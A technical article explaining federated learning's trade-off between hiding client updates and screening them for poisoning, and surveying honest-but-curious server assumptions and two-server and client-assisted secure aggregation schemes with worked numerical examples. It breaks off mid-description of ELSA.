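# Honest-but-Curious Servers and the Combination of Privacy with Poisoning Defences in Federated Learning

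## Why screening updates conflicts with hiding them, and what a passive server is

Federated learning trains one machine-learning model on data that stays with its owners, called clients, which may be phones, hospitals or banks. Each client trains a copy of the model on its own data and sends the resulting changes, called an update, to a server, which combines the updates into a new shared model. McMahan and colleagues introduced the term in 2016. Google has since used the method for its Gboard phone keyboard, and Apple for its QuickType keyboard and "Hey Siri".

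In federated learning, the server may be able to read private information out of a client's update, and a dishonest client may send an update that damages the model. The obvious way to protect privacy is to hide individual updates from the server, but this conflicts with the obvious defence against damaging updates, which is to let the server inspect them. Many schemes that offer both protections assume that the server follows the protocol and does nothing worse than study what it receives. Cryptographers call such a server honest-but-curious, semi-honest or passive, and people who design these systems disagree about how much to rely on this assumption.

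### One round of training

*Advances and Open Problems in Federated Learning* (Avent, Kairouz and colleagues, 2019) divides a training round into five steps. The server selects available clients (a phone might qualify only while idle, charging and on unmetered wi-fi). The selected clients download the current model and a training program. Each runs the program on its own data to compute an update. The server collects an aggregate of the updates, then applies it to the shared model. The standard aggregate is a weighted average. If client $i$ holds a fraction $w_i$ of the data and sends the update $u_i$, the model moves by $\sum_i w_i u_i$. With phones, a round typically draws 50 to 5,000 devices from a population of at least a million, and training takes 500 to 10,000 rounds. When the clients are organisations, there are usually 2 to 100 of them.

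The server receives no raw data, but an update is computed from the data, and the server can sometimes reverse the computation. Suppose a client trains the model $wx + b$ on a single example $x$, and let $g$ be the derivative of the error with respect to the prediction. The gradient is $gx$ for $w$ and $g$ for $b$, so a server that receives both can divide the first by the second to recover $x$. Larger batches mix the examples together, which used to limit such attacks. *Cascading Gradient Inversion via LT-Code Inspired Peeling in Federated Learning* (Shariati and Alambardar Meybodi, 2026) shows that batch size now offers much less protection. Its attacker only observes an honestly trained network, yet after one round it recovers 94–100% of the images in batches of up to 128 from ImageNet, a standard photograph collection. The result is for FedSGD, in which a client sends the gradient of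 one batch. An update is harder to invert when the client takes several training steps before sending it.

Bonawitz, Ivanov and colleagues (2017) warn in *Practical Secure Aggregation for Privacy-Preserving Machine Learning* that a user's latest update can also sometimes reveal individual words the user typed. According to *A Unified Control Framework for Gradient Inversion Defense in Federated Learning* (2026), the attacks have since expanded to target language models and exploit leakage that builds up over several rounds.

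The second problem is poisoning. A malicious client can corrupt its training data and then train as usual, or it can write a harmful update directly. It may want to make the model fail in general or to plant a backdoor, which causes a chosen mistake on chosen inputs while the model works normally on everything else. *SRFed* (2026), a defence against poisoning, uses a simple example of each aim: clients that add random noise to their model parameters, and clients that relabel every example of one class as another. Averaging does not protect against a client that scales its update up far enough. Subtler attacks can also succeed. Avent and colleagues cite an experiment in which attackers who controlled 10% of the devices planted a backdoor even though the server ran anomaly detectors.

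### Three clients and a sum

Suppose three clients hold the updates 4, 5 and 100. (Real updates are vectors with up to millions of entries, but the arithmetic below works entry by entry.) The third client is either unusual or lying.

Secure aggregation is a protocol that reveals the sum of the updates and no single update. In the version of Bonawitz and colleagues, each pair of clients agrees on a random number, the mask, which one of them adds and the other subtracts. Let clients 1 and 2 agree on 7, clients 1 and 3 on 20, and clients 2 and 3 on −3. They then send:

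- Client 1: 4 + 7 + 20 = 31
- Client 2: 5 − 7 + (−3) = −5
- Client 3: 100 − 20 − (−3) = 83

The server adds 31, −5 and 83 and gets 109, the true sum, because each mask is added once and subtracted once. It cannot recover the 100 from these numbers. If the clients had held 30, 40 and 39 and agreed on the masks 0, 1 and −45, they would have sent the same three numbers. Bonawitz and colleagues make all such explanations equally likely by doing the arithmetic modulo a fixed number and drawing each mask uniformly from the whole range. The masked values then look uniformly random apart from their sum. Each pair of clients derives a short common seed by Diffie–Hellman key agreement, in which two parties swap public keys and arrive at the same secret. Both clients then expand the seed into the same long mask, so they don't have to exchange masks as long as the model.

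Phones drop out, though. If client 3 goes offline before it sends anything, the server holds 31 − 5 = 26, which is 4 + 5 plus 17 of uncancelled mask. The repair uses secret sharing, which splits a value into random-looking parts that reveal it only when enough of them are combined. In Shamir's scheme, to let any two of three people recover the number 5, one picks a line that equals 5 at zero, say $5 + 3x$, and hands out its heights at 1, 2 and 3 as the shares 8, 11 and 14. Any two shares determine the line and therefore the secret, while a single share is consistent with every possible secret. To require $t$ shares, one uses a polynomial of degree $t-1$, with the arithmetic done modulo a large prime. *LightSecAgg* (2021) works through this two-out-of-three case, which protects three clients against one curious participant. A simpler kind of secret sharing needs every share. For example, a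 client can split 100 into 137 and −37 and give one part to each of two servers. Each server adds up the parts it receives from all clients, and the two totals together give the sum of the clients' values.

In the protocol of Bonawitz and colleagues, every client starts by splitting the key behind its masks into shares and giving them to the other clients. If a client drops out, the survivors send the server their shares of its key, and the server rebuilds the missing masks and removes them. But if client 3 was merely slow, the server rebuilds 20 and −3, then receives the late 83, and can compute client 3's update as 83 + 20 − 3 = 100. So each client adds a second, private mask and shares its seed in the same way. For any given client, the survivors release shares of either the key or the seed, never both. When the server follows the protocol, the second mask protects updates that arrive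 late. Without it, a dishonest server could expose a client's update at will by falsely announcing that the client had dropped out.

### What the sum cannot show

The average of the three updates is 36.3, which is far from all of them. A robust aggregation rule replaces the average with a statistic that outliers affect less. Two examples are the median and the trimmed mean, which discards the highest and lowest values of each entry and averages the rest. Both give 5 here.

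Other rules compare updates by distance. *PRoVeFL* (Kasyap, Pradhan and colleagues, 2026) describes one of these, Krum, which takes $n$ updates and an assumed maximum of $f$ attackers. For each update, Krum computes the squared distance to every other update and adds up the $n - f - 2$ smallest. It keeps the single update with the lowest total. Three clients are too few even with one assumed attacker, because $n - f - 2$ is then zero and there are no distances to add. With five clients whose updates are 4, 5, 6, 7 and 100, and one assumed attacker, the scores are 5, 2, 2, 5 and 17,485, so Krum does not select the 100.

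All of these rules require the separate values. The numbers 36, 36 and 37 also add up to 109, and their median is 36, so the median cannot be computed from the sum alone. *FORTA* (2025) describes the conflict as one between resistance to malicious clients, which requires visible updates, and privacy, which requires hidden ones.

A server can in principle screen updates without seeing them, but doing so requires more computation or stronger trust assumptions. Cryptographers have known for decades how several parties can jointly compute any function of their private inputs without revealing them, even when some of the parties cheat. Avent and colleagues point out that the general-purpose methods are often too slow to use. Secure aggregation is fast because the server can add masked updates directly, but it can't sort or compare them that way. Designers therefore have few ways to reduce the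 computation: they can use a cruder check, add more servers, or assume a better-behaved adversary.

The most popular crude check is the norm check, which rejects an update whose length exceeds a set bound. The length, or $\ell_2$ norm, of a vector is the square root of the sum of its squared entries, so (3, 4) has length 5. With a bound of 10, the check accepts the 4 and the 5 and rejects the 100, but it would also accept a 10 from the third client. The check is attractive because it examines each update without comparing clients. *ELSA*, by Rathee, Shen and colleagues, splits the server's work between two operators and uses the norm check as its main defence. It also has to limit each entry, because cryptographic arithmetic wraps around. Modulo 100, for instance, an entry of 50 has the square 2,500, which counts as 0, so a huge update can pass for a tiny one. Even a check this simple used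 to be resource-intensive. Bonawitz and colleagues estimated in 2017 that a single cryptographic proof that an input lay in the right range would take more resources than their entire protocol.

### Passive, malicious and colluding

Avent and colleagues define the adversary at the server as someone with root access, meaning full control of the machine. A passive server can read every message that arrives but cannot tamper with the training, while a malicious server can do both. Passivity restricts only how the server behaves towards others, so it may still keep every message indefinitely and run any computation on them. The attack of Shariati and Alambardar Meybodi shows how much a server can learn this way when it sees single updates.

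Unlike a passive server, a malicious server can alter the model it sends out so that clients' updates leak more. *TIGER* (2026), an attack on the gradients of transformer models, assumes a passive server as the more realistic case, on the grounds that tampering extracts more but clients who audit the model may notice it. A malicious server can also attack the training result instead of clients' privacy. Kasyap and colleagues list skewing weights, dropping honest clients' updates, altering updates, and colluding with malicious clients to let their contributions in.

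A passive server is not the same as a trusted one, and differential privacy is where the two most easily get confused. Differential privacy is a bound on how much one person's or one client's data can change what an observer sees. For a randomised procedure $A$, any two datasets $D$ and $D'$ that differ by all the records of one client, and any set $S$ of possible outputs, it requires

$$P(A(D) \in S) \le e^{\varepsilon} P(A(D') \in S) + \delta.$$

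A small $\varepsilon$ means strong protection. At $\varepsilon = 0.1$, one client's data can raise the probability of any output by about 11%, and at $\varepsilon = 3$ by a factor of 20, with $\delta$ as a small extra allowance. In central differential privacy, the server collects the true updates and adds random noise to the aggregate before anyone else sees it. This protects clients from whoever receives the model but not from the server, which has already seen the updates. In local differential privacy, each client adds noise before sending anything, so the guarantee holds whatever the server does. However, each client's noise must then be comparable in size to the signal in its own data, which reduces accuracy.

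Non-colluding servers are two or more servers whose separate operators are assumed not to share what they see. With the additive shares above, one server holds 137 and the other −37, and neither number alone reveals the original value, 100. This assumption is separate from passivity, because two servers can follow the protocol exactly and still recover the 100 by combining their shares. Some designs need both assumptions. *Secure Byzantine-Robust Machine Learning*, for example, applies distance-based rules using two passive, non-colluding servers.

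Servers can also collude with clients. If clients 1 and 2 tell the server that they sent 4 and 5, the server subtracts 9 from the total of 109 and learns that the rest sent 100. No protocol that reveals the sum can prevent this, and *Aggregation Service for Federated Learning* (2022) explicitly excludes the case where all clients but one collude with the server. The realistic aim is aggregator obliviousness, a term used by Mansouri, Önen and colleagues in *SoK*, a review of secure aggregation. It means that a passive server and the clients colluding with it learn nothing about the honest clients beyond the total of their inputs.

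The number of colluding clients a protocol can withstand depends on whether the server is passive or malicious. Let $t$ be the number of shares needed to rebuild a secret. Bonawitz and colleagues prove privacy against a passive server as long as fewer than $t$ clients collude. Against a malicious server, they need $2t > n + c$, where $n$ is the number of clients and $c$ is the number who collude. This condition prevents the server from removing both masks from a client's update, which would take $t$ shares of the key and $t$ shares of the seed, or $2t$ in total. For each client targeted, honest clients release only one kind of share and colluding clients release both, so the server gets at most $n + c$ shares. With 300 clients and $t = 201$, the protocol withstands 99 colluding clients, and any sum the server learns still combines at least 102 honest updates.

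### Three guarantees a server can break

"Secure against a malicious server" can mean several things, because a server can break three different guarantees.

Input privacy guarantees that nobody learns more about a client's update than the agreed output reveals. In the example, the server may learn that the total is 109 but not that client 3 sent the 100. Output correctness guarantees that the published aggregate is the one the protocol prescribes, with the poisoning checks applied. A server that announces 150, or that accepts the 100 when it should fail a norm check, breaks this guarantee without learning anything about any client. Delivery guarantees that an output appears at all, and a server can break it by shutting down.

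A passive server threatens only input privacy, because by definition it computes the correct result and delivers it. A malicious server also threatens correctness and availability, but most protocols that claim to resist one protect only privacy. Bonawitz and colleagues say that their proof for the malicious case covers only input privacy, and that correctness and availability are much harder to guarantee once some clients misbehave. The protocol from Rathee and colleagues, which uses two servers, keeps clients' inputs private even if one server is malicious, but it guarantees a correct norm check and sum only if the corrupt server is passive. Clients can also prevent delivery. In the 2017 protocol, a client that sends malformed messages can make so many others abort that the protocol produces no sum.

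*Privacy-Preserving Federated Averaging with Byzantine Aggregators in Asynchronous Networks* (2026) distinguishes privacy-Byzantine adversaries, who attack confidentiality, from integrity-Byzantine ones, who attack the result ("Byzantine" is the standard word in distributed computing for a participant that may do anything). Many comparison tables don't make this distinction, and use a single tick for malicious servers without showing which guarantee it stands for. Kasyap and colleagues, for example, mark ELSA as covering malicious servers, but not RoFL, an earlier single-server scheme with norm checks. Rathee and colleagues think that RoFL probably does keep updates private from a malicious server, although its designers never considered the case.

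### The usual mixed model

Work that combines privacy with poisoning defences often assumes that clients may be malicious but the server is passive. In *SRFed*, a typical example, the server receives encrypted models, screens them and averages those that pass. The threat model assumes that the server does this honestly but tries to infer private data. Kasyap and colleagues compare their own scheme with sixteen earlier ones, six of which cover malicious clients but not a malicious server.

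Even with malicious clients, this threat model falls well short of the worst case, partly because the server runs the screening. The screening protects the model only against clients. Anyone who controls the server can skip the check or change the model directly, without submitting a poisoned update.

The server also chooses who takes part in each round. A dishonest operator could fill a round with invented clients and leave one real client's update exposed in the sum, so any assumed limit on the number of malicious clients depends partly on the server's honesty. Phones generally cannot reach one another directly or check one another's identity, so they exchange public keys through the server. If the server swapped those keys for its own, it could pose as all of a client's partners and collect every share of that client's secrets. Bonawitz and colleagues rule this out by assuming either an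 independent registry of keys or a server that behaves honestly in its first message. Protocols built for malicious servers often keep some assumption of this kind. The malicious-server version in *Secure Aggregation for Privacy-Preserving Federated Learning on Clinical EEG Data* (2026) still assumes an honest set-up phase, and its proofs and signatures constrain the server only after the clients have registered their keys.

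An adversary may get the root access in Avent and colleagues' definition through their job or by breaking in. A company that runs a server under its own name has some reason to follow the protocol and only observe, but an intruder with the same access has much less.

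## The view that a passive server is enough

A company that runs federated learning has paid for the training and wants a working model, so it has little to gain from rigging its own poisoning checks. But it might benefit from reading clients' updates. *DSFL* (Herath, Rahulamathavan and colleagues, 2025) defends its choice of passive servers on these grounds, arguing that a service provider may try to extract insights from users' data for commercial reasons without meaning any harm.

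The best argument for this view is that audits are better at catching tampering than copying. A server that skips a check, swaps keys or sends different models to different clients departs from the protocol, and an auditor with access to its software and message logs has some chance of noticing. A server that copies the updates and studies them in private still sends exactly the messages it should, so audits can't rule this out. It is therefore reasonable to use cryptography against copying and to leave tampering to audits, contracts and fines. Protection against a passive server also works against anyone who obtains the server's records after training, such as a thief or a court that orders the operator to hand them over, because they see only what a passive server saw.

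Assuming a passive server also saves designers a lot of work. They can rely on the server to run the screening, so they don't need a proof that it did. They can also take a robust aggregation rule designed for visible updates and run it unchanged on hidden ones.

### Multiplying numbers that neither server knows

*Secure Byzantine-Robust Machine Learning* (He, Karimireddy and Jaggi, 2020) showed how to do this with two passive, non-colluding servers, and many later schemes keep that layout. The model server obtains the aggregate. The screening server decides how much weight each client gets, and for Krum and similar rules it needs the distance between every pair of updates to do so.

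Each client sends one additive share of its update to each server. Client 3's shares of its 100 are again 137 and −37, and suppose client 1 splits its 4 into 50 and −46. Each server subtracts client 1's share from client 3's, so the model server gets 137 − 50 = 87 and the screening server gets −37 + 46 = 9. These add up to the true difference, 96, but neither server can compute it from its own number alone.

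Squaring the difference is harder, because (87 + 9)² includes the product of 87 and 9, and each server knows only one of them. The servers get around this with a Beaver triple, which Donald Beaver introduced in 1991. It consists of two random numbers $a$ and $b$ and their product $c$. The servers hold all three as shares from a preparatory step, so neither server knows any of them. To multiply two hidden numbers $x$ and $y$, the servers pool their shares of $x-a$ and $y-b$, which reveals nothing about $x$ and $y$ because $a$ and $b$ act as random masks. They then use the identity

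$$xy = c + (x-a)b + (y-b)a + (x-a)(y-b).$$

Each term on the right is either known to both servers or a hidden number multiplied by a known one, so each server can work out its own share of the product. Here $x$ and $y$ are both 96. With $a = 10$, $b = 7$ and $c = 70$, the calculation runs as follows:

| | Model server | Screening server | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Difference between the updates | 87 | 9 | 96 |
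| $a$ | 3 | 7 | 10 |
| $b$ | 5 | 2 | 7 |
| $c$ | 30 | 40 | 70 |
| Difference minus $a$ (pooled) | 84 | 2 | 86 |
| Difference minus $b$ (pooled) | 82 | 7 | 89 |
| Squared difference | 8,381 | 835 | 9,216 |

The screening server's last entry is 40 + 86 × 2 + 89 × 7 = 835. The model server does the same calculation with its own shares and also adds 86 × 89, which only one server should add. It gets 8,381 and sends this to the screening server, which adds 835 to get the squared distance, 9,216. For a real update, the servers repeat this for every entry in the update and add up the results, using a fresh triple for each multiplication.

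The other two squared distances are 1 (clients 1 and 2) and 9,025 (clients 2 and 3). Krum needs more than three clients, but a simpler rule could drop the client whose squared distances to the others have the largest total. The totals for clients 1, 2 and 3 are 9,217, 9,026 and 18,241, so client 3 gets a weight of 0 and the others get ½ each. The screening server splits these weights into shares too, and the servers use more triples to multiply them by the updates. The screening server then sends its share of the result to the model server, which recovers the weighted sum, 4.5. The model server never sees the distances or the weights. The screening server can work out from the distances which clients sent similar updates, but it never sees the updates themselves.

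The protocol's distances are exact, so its aggregate is identical to the one the same rule would produce from visible updates. A better distance-based rule can therefore replace Krum without a new protocol. For the same reason, any attack that defeats the rule when updates are visible will also defeat it under the protocol.

Clients do very little extra work. Each sends two vectors instead of one, so He, Karimireddy and Jaggi put the upload time at no more than twice that of ordinary federated learning. Clients send a single message, exchange no keys, and can drop out without leaving masks for others to remove.

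The paper is less clear about collusion. Its security model allows a server to collude with malicious clients, but the paper later lists as a key assumption that the servers have no incentive to do so, "perhaps enforced via a potential huge penalty if exposed". A penalty only deters operators who expect to be caught, and two operators who quietly pool their records leave no more trace in the protocol than one operator who copies them. This is a problem for the whole two-server approach. The argument from audits supports the assumption that each server is passive, but it does little to support the assumption that the servers don't collude. To accept that, one has to believe that the two operators have competing interests or would each refuse to break the law for the other.

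An appendix describes a three-server version that also hides the distances. The third server supplies the triples and helps the other two compare hidden numbers, so they can sort the distances and run Krum without anyone seeing them. This version needs more communication and adds another operator who must not collude.

### Billions of multiplications per round

The experiment in the 2020 paper used five clients, a network with 1.2 million parameters and a single laptop processor, and it assumed the triples were already available. Increasing the number of clients from five to 32 raises the number of pairs from 10 to 496. With a model of 11 million parameters, comparing all of them takes about 5.5 billion multiplications per round.

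Zhang, Fang and colleagues (2025), in *Practical Framework for Privacy-Preserving and Byzantine-robust Federated Learning*, measured the time and data transfer this requires. They ran Multi-Krum, which averages several of the updates with the lowest Krum scores instead of keeping one, with 32 clients and ResNet-18, an image classifier of about that size. The two servers took 10,814 seconds to prepare each round and 4,031 seconds to run it, about four hours in total, and exchanged 16 terabytes of data during the preparation. Operators can do the preparation in advance, but preparing and running 500 rounds at this speed would still take 86 days.

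Their own design, ABBR, also uses two passive, non-colluding servers, but it shrinks the updates before comparing them. Suppose two updates differ by (3, 4), so their squared distance is 25. Giving each entry a random sign and adding the results produces 7 or −7 half the time and 1 or −1 the other half. The squares, 49 and 1, average 25, so averaging the squares over many random sign patterns estimates the squared distance, however long the original vectors are. The signs don't depend on anyone's data, so both servers can know them, and each can apply them to its own shares by addition and subtraction. With 32 clients, ABBR replaces the 11 million entries with 2,332 signed sums and multiplies only those. It screens updates with these short vectors, then aggregates the accepted updates at full length.

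This cuts the preparation for Multi-Krum from 10,814 seconds to 125, and the round itself from 4,031 seconds to 6.5. It also reduces the 16 terabytes to 3.5 gigabytes. Even with 128 clients, a round takes less than 15 minutes, including preparation.

ABBR estimates squared distances, normally to within 10% of the true value, so a malicious update close to the cut-off can be accepted. To limit the damage, the servers scale down any accepted update that is longer than the median to the length of the shortest one.

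Zhang and colleagues tested ABBR with four robust rules against six attacks, usually with two malicious clients among the ten in each round. Without an attack, most versions lost at most 0.6 percentage points of accuracy compared with the same rule on full-length updates. FLAME, a rule that clusters updates by direction, lost the most, falling from 77.9% to 75.4% on CIFAR-10, a standard set of small photographs. One attack trains a backdoored update to look normal and then scales it up. Against it on CIFAR-10, Multi-Krum stayed about 80% accurate with or without ABBR, and the backdoor worked on only about 2% of the targeted inputs.

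They also tried attackers who knew the rule and every honest update, with 20 malicious clients out of 100. FLAME with ABBR still reached at least 81.2% accuracy on CIFAR-10, while plain averaging fell to 10%, which is no better than guessing. They ran all of these accuracy tests on visible updates to save time, so the accuracy and timing figures come from separate experiments. This shortcut is reasonable because the cryptography should change the results only by rounding.

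Qin, Yang and Tang (2025), in *Efficient Byzantine-Robust Privacy-Preserving Federated Learning via Dimension Compression*, compare each client's update with a single reference instead of with every other client's update. They adapt FLTrust, a rule in which the server trains the reference update on a small dataset that it trusts. The rule weights each client by its update's cosine similarity to the reference, which is 1 if the two point the same way and 0 if they are at right angles. Updates that point away from the reference get a weight of zero, and the rule scales the rest to the reference's length. With 32 clients, this takes 32 comparisons instead of 496.

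In their protocol, each client adds a random mask $r$ to its update $g$ and sends the result to one passive server. It gives the other passive server the seed from which to generate $r$. The servers then find the length of the update from

$$\|g\|^2 = \|g+r\|^2 + \|r\|^2 - 2(g+r)\cdot r.$$

For the update (3, 4) and the mask (10, −2), the masked update is (13, 2), and the formula gives 173 + 104 − 252 = 25. Only the last term combines numbers from both servers. The servers compute that term with Paillier encryption, which lets a server add encrypted numbers and multiply them by known ones without decrypting them. This is slow, so the servers first compress the vectors by random projection. For ResNet-18, this reduces 11.2 million entries to about 1,120.

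In the tests, up to 40% of clients were malicious. Some reversed their updates, multiplied them by six, added noise or relabelled their data, while others used attacks optimised against particular robust rules. On CIFAR-10 and on photographs of house numbers, the scheme stayed about as accurate as FLTrust run on visible updates. Compression cut the computation by a factor of 25 to 35.

That ratio is more informative than the absolute running times, because Qin and colleagues ran Paillier with a 512-bit modulus. Researchers first factored a number of that size in 1999, and anyone who factors the modulus can decrypt everything. A real deployment would need at least 2,048 bits, which makes every encrypted operation far slower. It would also need a clean reference dataset that resembles the clients' data and an operator trusted to choose it well.

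### Cheaper masks and colluding clients

Some designs avoid encrypted multiplication altogether, which can make them fragile. In LSFL, an earlier two-server scheme, each client sends one server its update plus random noise and the other its update minus the same noise, so that averaging the two recovers the update. For screening, the second server tells the first the difference between half of each client's masked update and the average of all updates. Herath and colleagues show that a single dishonest client can break this scheme. Subtracting one client's difference from another's cancels the average, so if a client tells the first server what it sent to the second, the first server can work out what every other client sent to the second. It can then combine these masked updates with the copies it already has to recover every update.

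The replacement, DSFL, has the servers exchange sums over overlapping groups of clients instead, and scores each client by how far its groups lie from the overall average. The abstract presents DSFL as removing LSFL's reliance on non-colluding servers, but the security proofs still assume that both servers are passive and do not collude. DSFL aims to fix collusion between one server and one client.

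DSFL's results look impressive. With data spread evenly among clients, and 30% of them maliciously relabelling their data and reversing their updates, DSFL reached 97.25% accuracy on CIFAR-10 and 68.03% on CIFAR-100, a harder set with 100 classes. A round with ten clients took 55.9 milliseconds, compared with 22.4 for plain averaging and 1,020.3 for a scheme based on homomorphic encryption.

There are good reasons to distrust the comparison, though. Plain averaging without any attackers reached only 55.16% on CIFAR-100, 13 points below DSFL under attack. A defended model under attack shouldn't do much better than an ordinary model that isn't attacked, so the baselines were probably poorly tuned. When the data were spread unevenly, plain averaging also scored higher with 20% attackers (28.10%) than with 10% (9.39%). The timing is hard to interpret too. DSFL's reported message size is 1,088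 kilobytes, while a single ResNet-18 update takes about 45 megabytes at four bytes per parameter. The 55.9 milliseconds must come from a much smaller model than the one in the CIFAR tests, or from heavily compressed updates.

*Efficient Byzantine-Robust and Provably Privacy-Preserving Federated Learning* (Nie, Li and colleagues, 2024) needs only one passive server, because the clients do the screening themselves. The server publishes a reference model, and each client sends a zero-knowledge proof that its own model is close enough to the reference in both distance and direction. The proof convinces the server of this without revealing anything else. It also covers the masked model that the client sends, so a client can't generate the proof from one model and submit another.

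The scheme's weak point is its mask, a secret random vector that all clients add to their models and remove after the server has averaged them. Because every client uses the same mask, it cancels when the server subtracts one client's model from another's. If the mask is 30, the server receives 34, 35 and 130 in place of 4, 5 and 100, and can calculate that the original values differ by 1, 95 and 96. It can do this for every parameter, which reveals far more than one total distance per pair of models. A single client could also expose all the others by telling the server the mask. Nie and colleagues assume that the server does not collude with clients, and without that assumption their scheme would offer almost no privacy.

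### Small groups under a single server

A second independent operator is hard to find, so designers have also looked for ways to screen updates with one server and ordinary secure aggregation. The simplest is to divide the clients into small groups and run secure aggregation within each. The server learns each group's average but no individual update, and it applies a robust aggregation rule to the averages.

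Zhu, Wang and colleagues (2022), in *Byzantine-Robust Federated Learning with Optimal Statistical Rates*, use random groups in this way and propose combining them with secure aggregation to protect clients from a passive server. Because the server can read the group averages, it can run rules that would be far too slow on hidden data. This matters for large models because attackers can shift every entry of an entry-by-entry median a little. In the worst case, the total error grows with the square root of the number of parameters, which is a factor of 1,000 for a million parameters. Newer rules avoid most of this error by searching for directions in which the updates vary suspiciously widely. Grouping also helps these rules, because the averages of honest groups vary less than individual honest updates.

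However, one attacker can spoil a whole group's average. The average of 4, 5, 4, 5 and 100 is 23.6, and the attacker can shift it further by sending 500 instead of 100. With 100 clients in groups of five, ten attackers can spoil 10 of the 20 groups if each lands in a different one. Half of the averages are then bad, and no rule that relies on an honest majority can be expected to work. With random grouping, a group has a chance of about 0.9⁵, or 59%, of containing no attacker, so attackers who make up 10% of the clients should affect about 41% of the averages the server receives.

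The group size determines how bad this gets. For 100 clients and ten attackers:

| Clients per group | Number of groups | Spoiled in the worst case | Spoiled on average |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 50 | 20% | 19% |
| 5 | 20 | 50% | 41% |
| 10 | 10 | 100% | 65% |

Pairs are fairly robust, but they give little privacy because they combine each update with only one other. Groups of ten give much better privacy, but the attackers should win in a typical round. Groups of five are a compromise, but the risk adds up over many rounds. The chance that random grouping puts all ten attackers in different groups is about 10%, so this should happen about 50 times in a training run of 500 rounds. Even when the rule works perfectly, it wastes data, because rejecting eight spoiled groups removes 30 honest clients along with the ten attackers.

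Small groups also make collusion easier, since four clients working with the server are enough to expose the fifth member of their group. Zhu and colleagues rule this out by assuming that the server does not pose as a client or recruit any.

### Letting the clients do the arithmetic

BREA (So, Güler and Avestimehr, 2020) gives a single server the exact distances without groups by using the clients in place of the second server. Each client splits its update with Shamir's scheme and sends one share to every other client. The clients then compute the distances on those shares.

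Suppose client 1 hides its 4 in the line $4 + 2x$ and client 2 hides its 5 in the line $5 + x$. At the points 1, 2 and 3, client 1's shares are 6, 8 and 10, and client 2's are 6, 7 and 8. Three people each hold both clients' shares for one point. Each person subtracts one share from the other and squares the result, which gives 0, 1 and 4. These numbers lie on a curve whose value at zero is the squared distance between the clients' hidden numbers. The server collects them and computes 3 × 0 − 3 × 1 + 4 = 1, which equals (4 − 5)².

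However, squaring a line produces a quadratic, which takes three points to determine instead of two. In general, if $t$ shares reveal an update, the server needs $2t-1$ answers to recover a distance. With 100 clients and $t = 34$, the scheme keeps updates private from 33 colluding clients, but at least 67 clients must stay online and answer correctly. If some clients lie, the server needs still more answers to detect and correct the errors.

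Once the server has the distances, it runs Multi-Krum and announces which clients it has selected. The others add up their shares of the selected updates and send back the totals, which the server uses to recover the sum.

Zhang and colleagues prefer two servers to this arrangement because of the load it puts on clients. A Shamir share is as long as the update itself, so with 100 clients and ResNet-18, each client would upload 99 shares of about 45 megabytes, or more than 4 gigabytes per round. Mai, Yan and Pang (2024) reduce this load in RFLPA by packing many entries into each polynomial, which shortens the shares, and by comparing each update with a reference update from the server, as FLTrust does, instead of with every other update. They report savings of more than 75% in both communication and computation compared with BREA.

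*SRFed* removes the exchange of shares by using functional encryption. A functional key unlocks only the result of one calculation on the encrypted data, whereas an ordinary key unlocks all of the data. The clients encrypt their models and give the server keys that reveal how far each layer of a model extends in the direction of the same layer of the current shared model. If a layer of the shared model is (3, 4) and the client's version is (5, 6), the server learns (3 × 5 + 4 × 6) / 5 = 7.8 and nothing else about that layer. The server therefore learns 20 numbers per client if the model has 20 layers.

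The server sorts the clients into clusters by these numbers and rejects the cluster whose members agree least with one another. It always rejects one cluster, so it excludes honest clients even when nobody is attacking. The design addresses only label flipping and added noise. Its main advantage is lower traffic, since it sends about one encrypted number per parameter, compared with 13 for ShieldFL, an earlier scheme based on homomorphic encryption.

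BREA, RFLPA and SRFed spread the secrets among the clients but let the server decide whose updates count. In BREA, the clients add up the shares of the updates the server selects. In RFLPA, they apply the weights it announces, and in SRFed, they issue a key for the list of clients it sends. A malicious server could name a single client, and the others would help it decrypt that client's update. ELSA's two-server design avoids this. In the single-server schemes, clients could refuse any list below a minimum length, but the server could pad the list with invented clients.

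## The view that only robustness should depend on a passive server

ELSA keeps clients' updates private even if one of its two servers is malicious, but it guarantees a correct norm check and total only if both servers follow the protocol. People who favour this split would rely on a passive server for correct output, and so for protection against poisoning, but not for input privacy.

| What the two servers do | Input privacy | Output correctness |
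|---|---|---|
| Both follow the protocol and keep their records apart | Yes | Yes |
| One is malicious and the other is honest | Yes | No |
| Both follow the protocol but pool their records | No | Yes |

### Who loses from a wrong result

The main argument for the split starts from the same incentives as the case for passive servers. An operator wants a working model but may also want the data. It can test the model for damage, whereas clients usually can't tell whether anyone has read their updates. But an operator who wants the data has a motive to tamper as well as to read, so it is odd to assume that it will study every message it receives but never send a malformed one to learn more.

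*Verifiable Distributed Aggregation Functions* (Barnes, Cook and colleagues, 2026), a draft specification for collecting private statistics over the internet, divides trust in a similar way. Clients trust the servers not to collude, and the organisation that collects the result trusts them to compute it correctly. That organisation can also run one of the servers itself, in which case at least one server's operator has a strong incentive to compute the sum correctly.

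Rathee and colleagues made this split for a more practical reason. They left correctness against a malicious server to future work because the standard techniques work poorly with so many clients.

The incentive argument works for an organisation, but other people can control its server. A bribed employee doesn't share the organisation's interest in a sound model, and neither does an intruder who wants to plant a backdoor. Testing would probably expose crude sabotage but could easily miss a backdoor.

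Server operators with competing interests are less likely to collude, but one may gain from spoiling the result. Suppose two banks run the servers for a shared fraud detector. Each has a good reason to keep its records from the other, but either might be happy with a model that misses fraud at the other bank. The best second operator is probably one that has no use for the data and no stake in the model.

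Adding servers also makes correctness easier to break. Suppose that each server independently has a 1% chance of being under an attacker's control. With two servers, the attacker has a 0.01% chance of controlling both, which is necessary to break privacy, but about a 2% chance of controlling at least one, which is enough to break correctness. A third server would lower the risk to privacy to 0.0001% and raise the risk to correctness to about 3%. Barnes and colleagues suggest using more than two servers to guard against corruption, but this helps only with privacy.

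### How ELSA checks an update

In ELSA, each client sends one message to each server and can then go offline. The client writes every entry of its update in binary and splits each bit into two random-looking bits, which match if the original bit is 0 and differ if it is 1. Client 1's entry of 4 is 0100 in four-bit binary, so the client might send 1101 to server A and 1001 to server B.

Neither string reveals the 4, but both servers can count the digits. Four bits can't hold a number above 15, so client 3 can't submit its 100. Rathee and colleagues took this crude limit from Prio+, an earlier two-server system that protects privacy only against a passive server.

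The servers can't add numbers in this form, so they convert them to additive shares. If server A holds the bit $p$ and server B holds $q$, the client's bit is $p + q - 2pq$. If both bits are 1, this correctly gives 1 + 1 − 2 = 0. Only the term $pq$ depends on both servers' bits.

They compute this product by oblivious transfer, in which a sender offers two messages and the receiver takes one without the sender learning which. Server A picks a random number $r$ and offers $-r$ and $p - r$. Server B takes the first if $q = 0$ and the second if $q = 1$, so it gets $pq - r$. Server A keeps $r$, and the servers' numbers add up to $pq$.

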